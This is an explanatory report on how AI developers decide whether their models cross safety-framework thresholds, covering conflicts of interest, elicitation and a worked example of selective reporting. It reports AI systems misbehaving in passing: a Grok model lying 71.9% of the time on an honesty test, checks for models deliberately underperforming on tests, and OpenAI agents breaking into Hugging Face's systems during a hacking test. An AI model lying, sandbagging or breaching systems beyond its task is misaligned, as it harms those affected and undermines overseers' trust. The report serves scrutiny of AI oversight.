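# When AI developers measure the results that trigger their own safety commitments

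## What are the commitments, and who decides when they apply?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes, ahead of time, what it will do if its models become capable of causing severe harm. For example, the developer might promise that if a model can help someone with ordinary scientific training make a known biological weapon, it will not release the model without strong protections against such use. The level of ability that triggers a promise like this is called a capability threshold. The promised response may include restrictions on the product, tighter security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that a thief would need to run a copy), review by outsiders or a halt to development.

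The developer usually also decides whether the condition that triggers a commitment has been met. Its staff choose the test, run it and interpret the score, and its executives decide what follows. Deciding that the condition has been met can delay the company's own product and tie up its engineers for weeks. How much this matters depends on what each company has promised and on who inside it acts.

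### How the promises began

In 2023 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with the proposal. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The commitments were conditional, which suited a field that could not agree on when dangerous models would arrive. A company that thought they were decades away could sign up with little immediate burden, and one that expected them soon would have a plan. METR later counted twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

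Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, contains four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons within reach of people with a basic technical background, and another covers novel chemical and biological weapons that now require rare experts. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage if they had harmful goals. The fourth covers AI that automates research, including AI research.

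Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it introduces an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

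Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has five, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have one each, and AI that speeds up or automates AI research has two. Each level has an alert threshold just below it, which signals that a model may reach the critical level before the next scheduled assessment. Version 3.1 also introduced two "tracked" levels for lesser dangers.

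### From a test to a decision

Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how a single result travels through one of these procedures.

OpenAI's staff first develop a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and how an AI model would help them. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then approves it. For cyberattacks, the resulting Critical threshold is reached if a model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

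OpenAI then picks or builds the tests. Some are automated, and for these the company sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores at which a model may have reached the capability in question. Others, which OpenAI calls deep dives, are expert attempts to make the model do harm, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside evaluators. For Astra, the automated tests included ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100%, but its training data might have included the same flaws, which makes the score less informative. OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and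 used two flaws that nobody had reported.

A score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. OpenAI's rule is to test with the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). The company treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Developers do not always manage this. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. Its public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes that admission, along with the company's judgment that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

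The next step is to compare the results with the threshold, which in the Astra case took judgment as well as scores. OpenAI's experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and in the operating system it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's rights to full control. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI had to judge whether these two targets, together with the benchmarks, were enough to stand for many. It decided that they were, against its own commercial interest, though a more reluctant company could have found the same evidence insufficient.

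Formally, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can determine that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If scores on the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A score above them is not conclusive, and the group weighs it with the other evidence. Thorough elicitation therefore matters a great deal, because a half-hearted attempt produces a low score, which may end the review.

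OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and can do so without the group. A board committee has oversight, and the board can reverse a decision. While the Astra assessment was under way, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff below the group, and OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

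The determination, the formal decision based on the measurements, came in two stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

Anthropic organises the same work around its risk report, an assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models that it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts run the assessments and draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards.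 Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

Google follows a similar sequence. For weapons of mass destruction, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) starts with threat modelling, then covers assessments against the critical and tracked levels, outside testing, and a check on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, before reaching a conclusion. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the process as a holistic assessment that ends by explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of the framework added a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes that section as thin and finds that the process still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

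| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves | Staff develop threat models, Safety Advisory Group approves | Google |
| Tests and elicitation | Internal experts; outside testers "as appropriate" | Internal staff; outside testers if OpenAI thinks the case warrants them | Google, with some outside testing |
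| Internal review | Staff feedback on the draft risk report | Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance |
| Determination | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group; CEO or delegate has the final word; board can reverse | Google, by holistic assessment |
| Main consequence | Planned safeguards and reporting; delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Mitigation, then a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
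| Amending the framework | Board, after consulting the Trust | CEO or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Google |

### Thresholds in numbers and thresholds in words

A few thresholds contain a number. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. OpenAI also offers an alternative without a number as an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

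Most thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's High level for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021. Google's threshold for research acceleration depends on whether AI progress has sped up "substantially" from historical rates. No test can settle what counts as "meaningful" or "substantially", so the developer makes a judgment based on benchmark scores, expert opinion and experience with earlier models.

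The contrast is smaller than it looks because the figure of one-fifth is exact, but the trigger metric, the quantity that OpenAI would compare with it, is an estimate. Someone must determine what counts as a generation of improvement and how long the same step took in 2024. A number still narrows the argument. If two people disagree about whether a threshold of one-fifth has been reached, they must disagree about some piece of data or method, which a third person can inspect, whereas people who disagree about "substantially" may agree on all the data.

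Anthropic's 2023 policy had more fixed rules than its current one. It relied on tests chosen in advance, a prescribed amount of computing power for elicitation, and a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the danger level. In October 2024 the company replaced these rules with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports this argument, because a benchmark can no longer measure improvement once a model gets everything right.

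In principle, the affirmative case is also the stricter rule, because the developer has to argue that danger is absent and cannot just point to a test the model failed. But in this procedure, whoever judges that argument works for the developer. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

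OpenAI has a partial answer to this problem. It has at times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it, as it did in its August announcement on Astra. Under this practice, uncertainty is a reason for caution, but OpenAI still decides how much uncertainty is enough to treat a model as over the threshold.

### What a determination sets in motion

Until February 2026, a positive determination could in principle stop Anthropic from training or deploying models, because its policy committed it not to do so without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that risk depends on the whole industry. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, it says, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.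 Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

The policy now has two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do. The other lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The columns differ modestly on known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic already runs the relevant protections and promises to maintain or improve them. They differ widely on automated research. Under the industry recommendations, developers would need a strong argument that not even a leading state could steal or misuse the model to catastrophic effect. Anthropic's own plans consist of ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logging of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and risk reports with outside review.

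Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both of which require it to have a model over the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. A mandatory delay therefore requires findings about both Anthropic's model and its competitors' models, and Anthropic makes both findings. The company can also pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so.

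Crossing a threshold therefore has smaller consequences for a developer than it did between 2023 and 2025. This makes it easier for a developer to find honestly that it has crossed one, but such a finding also does less to protect the public.

OpenAI's framework still binds the company more directly. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and security controls during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say publicly that it is doing so, remain more protective than the other developer, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

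The halt became an issue with Astra. Version 2 sets out no Critical standard, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described a revision as future work. In the meantime, OpenAI paused the activities involving Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls and continued others. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. Whether it amounted to the halt described in the framework depends on when OpenAI had "specified" the new controls, which was also for OpenAI to decide.

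Even so, OpenAI used more computing power and delayed some training. It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and it estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Its largest planned training run was on hold until 28 August. Not all of this followed from the determination. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which its agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released the model two days later. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

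At Google, a model that reaches a critical level needs mitigation and a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, version 3.1 raised the recommended protection of the model's weights to "Security Level 2+", which is meant to protect against insiders and non-state attackers. Because Google recommends this protection, it has more discretion than OpenAI, which uses the word "require". At the tracked levels, where the harm is smaller, Google scales its mitigation to match.

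### Who may change the rules

Each company can also rewrite the thresholds. Google issued four editions of its framework in 23 months. It released the latest without a press release, and that edition moved misalignment (AI systems that act against their developers' intentions), previously an exploratory category, into the category for AI research. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the usual process to the chief executive. The chief executive therefore has the final say on both where a threshold is set and whether a model has crossed it, unless the board reverses the decision. Changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework instead go through its legal department, and material changes go before a board committee.

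Anthropic partly separates the two powers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes. It has published nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

Some of these changes loosened the policy. Anthropic had originally set a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 it concluded that the abilities named in that threshold did not call for stronger safeguards, and downgraded it to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. The same revision lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after the company had finished a round three days late and decided that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 Anthropic removed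 sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stricter security standard had to protect against. Other changes tightened the policy. Since April 2026 the Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer.

Anthropic gives a reason for each change, and several of the reasons are good. It has promised to try not to weaken the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of public safety goals, simply because it cannot meet them, but it has made no such promise about the thresholds.

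## How can a developer's interests bias the result without anyone lying?

Measuring what a model can do takes many small decisions, such as which tasks to include, how long to let the model try and what to do with a run that crashed. Competent people can disagree about most of them. When the people making these decisions stand to gain from a particular result, their choices may favour it without anyone making a false statement, and often without anyone noticing. The size of the bias depends on how much the developer wants that result and how much the disputable decisions can change the measurement.

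### Why a developer might want a low reading

Under a safety framework, a positive finding can mean new safeguards, tighter security and a delayed release while competitors carry on. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A delay would not waste all of that, because Anthropic could use the computers to serve its existing models, but those would have to compete with rivals' newer ones.

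Public shareholders may add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes a possible future in which OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot first and analysts judge Anthropic "slow and too safe", even if the company made the right decision. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), however, the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Directors who accept an expensive finding can point to that duty, though it gives an analyst little guidance in choosing between two defensible baselines. Caution can also carry political risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its stance on safety could bring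 "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

The most direct account of the pressure comes from Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy and led the writing of version 3.0. When it came out in February 2026, he explained what he thought was wrong with the old version, under which Anthropic had promised not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The old policy's higher thresholds, for more advanced weapons and for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, seemed to require security against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had reached one could therefore have greatly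 damaged the company, with little public benefit that he could see.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

This is one insider's recollection, offered in support of a change he had been promoting for about a year. Even so, a company's own policy adviser rarely writes that the policy was distorting the company's risk assessment. His description of the pressure is better evidence than his assurance about the judgment calls, because someone inside a process has trouble noticing bias in his own judgment.

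Williams and Freund, writing for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, largely accept this reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They see three courses that Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept its promise to pause, honoured it and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause, which Anthropic had broadened in the second version of the policy. The broadened clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, as it did.

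Williams and Freund object that the escape clause would have moved the bias somewhere else. A company that relies on it has to show only that its model adds little to an existing danger, not that the model is safe, and it has an incentive to argue this even when the model adds a lot. Williams and Freund prefer the honest retreat. They add that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework" for now, because it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

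The retreat weakened the incentive that Karnofsky described, since a positive finding now rarely obliges Anthropic to stop. Some of the incentive remains, because Anthropic needs board and Trust approval if it argues from competitors' models, but not if a staff member concludes that the risk is low in absolute terms.

Experts outside the companies share the concern. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from -2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence threshold-setting averaged 1.54, the second-highest score. Concern that companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold averaged 1.44, and the survey's summary notes that they might do so unintentionally. The word "can" makes the first statement hard to reject, so its score is weak evidence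 of how often the problem occurs. On who should verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold, accredited third parties scored 1.28, state actors 0.89 and AI companies themselves 0.79. The experts preferred outside verifiers but also supported a role for the companies.

### Why a developer might want a high reading

A dangerous model is also a powerful one, and powerful models are easier to sell. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's strength. Anthropic's prospectus contains several such warnings. The company told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also told them that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its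 research, including its safety research.

That second disclosure concerns a quantity that also triggers one of Anthropic's commitments. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A high estimate of AI research acceleration would then give investors evidence that the plan is working and give the Responsible Scaling Officer reason to think that the strictest part of the policy may apply.

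However, a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes. Lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk, since investors may sue over one the company didn't disclose. Nolan thought the disclosures were perhaps the wildest any company had made when going public, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and trying to sound like a normal business.

A developer that wants governments to regulate AI, or wants the whole industry to slow down together, also has a reason to favour a high reading, because alarming results from its own tests strengthen its case. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the more cynical view that companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will entrust AI to a few large firms and shut out the rest. He points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and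 that experts with no stake in the companies are equally worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or higher.

These are good arguments against the idea that companies invented the danger, but they don't rule out a subtler bias, because sincere people also prefer some estimates to others. A researcher who has expected rapid acceleration for ten years may find the higher of two figures more believable and check it less carefully.

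There is no reason to expect the two incentives to cancel out. A company can gain from talking about the power of AI in general, or of next year's models, while hoping that the model it plans to release next week stays under the threshold. The balance also differs between companies, between thresholds and perhaps between departments. An outsider who sees only the final number does not know the direction of the bias, so they cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

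### The choices that move a result

One of the earliest choices is which tasks to use. A developer that measures research ability with short, well-defined coding problems will usually get a higher score than one that uses long projects with vague goals, and both can fairly call the result a measure of research ability. Staff also have to remove faulty tasks. If they look for faults mainly among the tasks the model unexpectedly solved, the score goes down, even if every removal is justified.

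A developer also decides which models a threshold covers. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework with an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. That may reflect real improvement, luck or tuning to the test, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

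The developer's choice of which version of a model to test can also bias the result. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before it answers. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". When Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, asked about them, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

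Gallagher may be right, but Google's explanation would also be troubling. If the underlying model was the same, a change in how it ran had nearly tripled its score on ARC-AGI-2, and tests without that change could hardly show what it could do. ARC-AGI-2 does not measure dangerous abilities, so the jump does not prove that Deep Think was dangerous, but it was a reason to test again and publish the results.

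Many thresholds concern an increase, so the result depends on the baseline. Suppose novices complete 20% of the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 45% with last year's models and 50% with the new one. The new model adds 30 percentage points compared with 2021 but only five compared with last year, so a developer could report that the extra risk was small. Over a long series of such reports, the small increases could add up to a very large one. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this by fixing the comparison at 2021. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also has a fixed reference, the pace of progress in 2018–2024. As Williams and Freund quote it, the threshold is two years of progress at that pace in a single year, though the pace is itself an estimate.

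Missing data can let a developer's interests influence the result. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and fails 40, while the other 20 runs end early because a tool broke. The score is 40% if the analyst counts the broken runs as failures and 50% if they are left out. Either rule is reasonable if the analyst picks it beforehand. But an analyst who already knows both scores, and knows that 45% triggers the safety commitment, may find it hard to choose without favoring the rule that gives 40%.

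Sometimes the developer has no measurement at all. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher read OpenAI's framework as also calling for safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was among those who found the wording perfectly clear. Even if OpenAI's reading was correct, that reading made the safeguards depend on a finding that nobody could reliably make, and OpenAI treated the lack of a good test as a reason not to apply them.

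Developers must also decide how to treat uncertainty and when to stop testing, and these two choices tend to reinforce each other. People ask more questions about a result they dislike. After an alarming score, developers look for leaked answers, faulty graders and lucky runs, and they often find something because tests of this kind usually have some flaws. They may report a reassuring score from an equally flawed test without making the same checks.

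### How much elicitation changes a score

How much effort to put into elicitation is perhaps the easiest of these choices to bias, because nobody has to do anything wrong. A team with a deadline stops once its prompts and tools work reasonably well. Published experiments suggest how much such a team might miss.

Extra attempts alone can make a large difference. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave an openly available model real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt at each problem and 56% with 250 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. Which figure is more relevant depends on the threat. A hacker can often try 250 attacks and see at once which one works, so the higher figure is closer to the real danger. Someone growing a pathogen cannot easily check 250 sets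 of instructions, so the single-attempt figure may be more relevant for that threat.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared published results on a wider range of techniques, including tools, prompting and scaffolds. It estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Matching most of the techniques would have taken more than five times as much, and matching some would have taken more than twenty times. Fine-tuning a model to use such a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper includes no new experiments, and inventors of techniques like to publish the benchmarks on which they do well, so the estimates may be too high.

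A factor of five is still large compared with the safety margins developers have used. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power. Missing one typical technique from the review would have used up most of that buffer, and missing one of the best would have far exceeded it. Anthropic admitted to weak elicitation in 2024, so this concern was not just theoretical.

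Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and newer models have some of these techniques built in, especially long reasoning, so the percentages will not carry over directly to 2026. But if Google's account of Deep Think is correct, how a developer runs a model can still change its score by more than 50 points.

### A worked example

A little freedom in the analysis can do a lot of harm when a model is close to a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and AI has in fact multiplied the pace by 2.1. The developer has crossed the threshold, but nobody can observe the 2.1 directly. Each analysis produces an estimate from a bell curve centered on 2.1 with a standard error of 0.4, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 1.7 and 2.5.

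The threshold of 2 is a quarter of a standard error below the true value (0.1 divided by 0.4). On a bell curve, about 40% of estimates fall below that point, so an honest developer that runs one analysis and reports it will miss the crossing that often through noise alone.

Now suppose the developer runs five analyses, each defensible, and reports the lowest estimate. It will report a crossing only if all five estimates are 2 or above. Each has about a 60% chance of being that high, so if their errors are independent, the chance that all five are is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The developer therefore misses the crossing about 92% of the time. Its reported figure averages about 1.6, well below the truth, even though each of the five analyses is unbiased.

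A team can bias the result without hiding any analyses. It can run one, dislike the answer, find a real flaw, fix it, run another, and stop once the result looks sensible. Everyone involved may remember this as careful debugging. If "sensible" means below 2, the team will need two and a half tries on average.

The 92% figure is too high for most real cases, because analyses of the same data are not independent. They share a model, logs, test results and often staff. If the tasks suited the model unusually well, all five estimates will be too high together, and picking the lowest helps less. Each estimate's error can be treated as the sum of a part shared by all five analyses and a part unique to each. The correlation between any two errors is then the shared part's fraction of the total variance.

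| Correlation between the five analyses | Chance that the lowest falls below 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 92% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 61% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 40% |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, a developer that can choose which analysis to report is 50% more likely to miss the crossing. The same table applies in reverse if the developer wants a high reading. If the true value is 1.9, the highest of five independent analyses is above 2 about 92% of the time. Anthropic also got a range when it used the AECI, its in-house combination of benchmarks, to estimate its own acceleration, which makes this kind of selection possible in either direction.

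Reporting all five analyses would remove most of the problem. If the five are independent and the developer averages them, the chance of a miss falls to about 29%, lower than with a single analysis.

It helps even more to require a developer to treat the threshold as reached unless it can rule this out with 95% confidence. With a threshold of 2, the developer then needs an estimate below about 1.34. When the true value is 2.1, a single analysis comes out that low only 3% of the time, and the lowest of five independent analyses does so about 14% of the time. Selective reporting still works under this rule, but much less often.

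The drawback of such a rule is false alarms. A developer whose true figure was 1.5, well below the threshold, would have to act as if it had crossed the threshold about 65% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome a false alarm is, which explains why developers have been more willing to follow the rule for some thresholds than for others.

### When developers have found against themselves

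Developers' interests don't decide everything, since developers have declared a threshold reached several times, and twice in 2025 they acted before they had proof.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which include tighter security for the model's weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High capability in biology. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

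Both companies therefore used something like the stricter rule in the worked example, and Anthropic may even have raised a false alarm. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This does not fit the simple theory that developers always interpret their results in the way least burdensome to them.

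A narrower theory fits better, namely that developers make positive findings when they can manage the consequences. In both cases the safeguards were ready. Anthropic had spent many months on its filters, and Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting so many teams to cooperate on them. OpenAI had announced in June 2025 that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology, and it was preparing for that. For both companies, a positive finding meant switching on existing protections and releasing the product, which was far easier than pausing. Anthropic's safeguards were ready partly because, that same month, it had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered. Karnofsky thinks protecting against them in the time available would have been unrealistic. That may well be true, but the company still changed the requirement shortly before it had to meet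 it.

This pattern has an innocent explanation. A well-run developer forecasts what its next model will be able to do and has the safeguards ready by the time of the finding, which was the purpose of the frameworks. When a finding and a finished safeguard appear together, an outsider cannot tell whether the company planned well or would have read the evidence differently if the safeguard had been late.

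With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI made the positive finding on cybersecurity but then interpreted its own rules in a way that spared it one of the consequences. A developer can measure honestly and still let its interests influence how it interprets its rules.

OpenAI's later finding on Astra is the best evidence against this kind of bias, because the company made it before all the necessary controls were in place and had to pause some work as a result. The pause was short, and news that a model might be too good at hacking is not purely bad publicity. But the pause was still a real setback, and OpenAI could have found arguments for avoiding it.

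None of these developers faced the situation that worried Karnofsky, in which a positive finding would have stopped the company for years because nobody knew how to build the safeguards. Anthropic's old policy could have put it in that situation, but the company dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, before declaring that any of its models had reached the relevant thresholds.

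## What happened when Anthropic measured its own acceleration?

If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, and dangers a company expected in a few years could appear within months. Anthropic set its threshold for automated research to detect this early. Between February and November 2026, the company judged several times whether it had reached the threshold, rewrote the definition twice and changed its answer from no to yes. Outsiders know more about this case than about most because METR read a private version of one of the company's risk reports and later described how it differed from the public one.

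### What counts as a doubling

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's models can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The company does not think its models are close to that. The dispute has been about the second, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

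To find dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double each of two baseline rates. The first is the pace it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and the second is the fastest pace it has seen without such contributions, sustained over at least three generations of models. Because extra staff or computing power could also speed up progress, it must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

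The word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast before the acceleration shows up in finished models. AI's role only has to be "plausible", so the company does not have to prove that AI caused the doubling.

Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its rate does much more than double the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer uses three times as much computing power as a year earlier, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these equal a ninefold increase in computing power, or a ninefold "effective scaleup". A second such year would bring the total to 81-fold. A developer progressing twice as fast would therefore get an 81-fold scaleup in one year, far more than the 18-fold that comes from doubling nine.

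For any other multiple of the baseline rate, the yearly scaleup is nine raised to that multiple. At 1.97 times the baseline, a figure that became important in the dispute, the scaleup is 9^1.97, or about 76.

| Rate of progress compared with the baseline | Effective scaleup in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 1.4 | 22-fold |
| 1.7 | 42-fold |
| 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 1.97 | 76-fold |
| 2 | 81-fold |
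| 2.8 | 470-fold |

A developer progressing at 1.97 times the baseline rate needs a year and about six days to make two years' worth of progress. None of the estimates in this case is nearly precise enough to distinguish that rate from a doubling.

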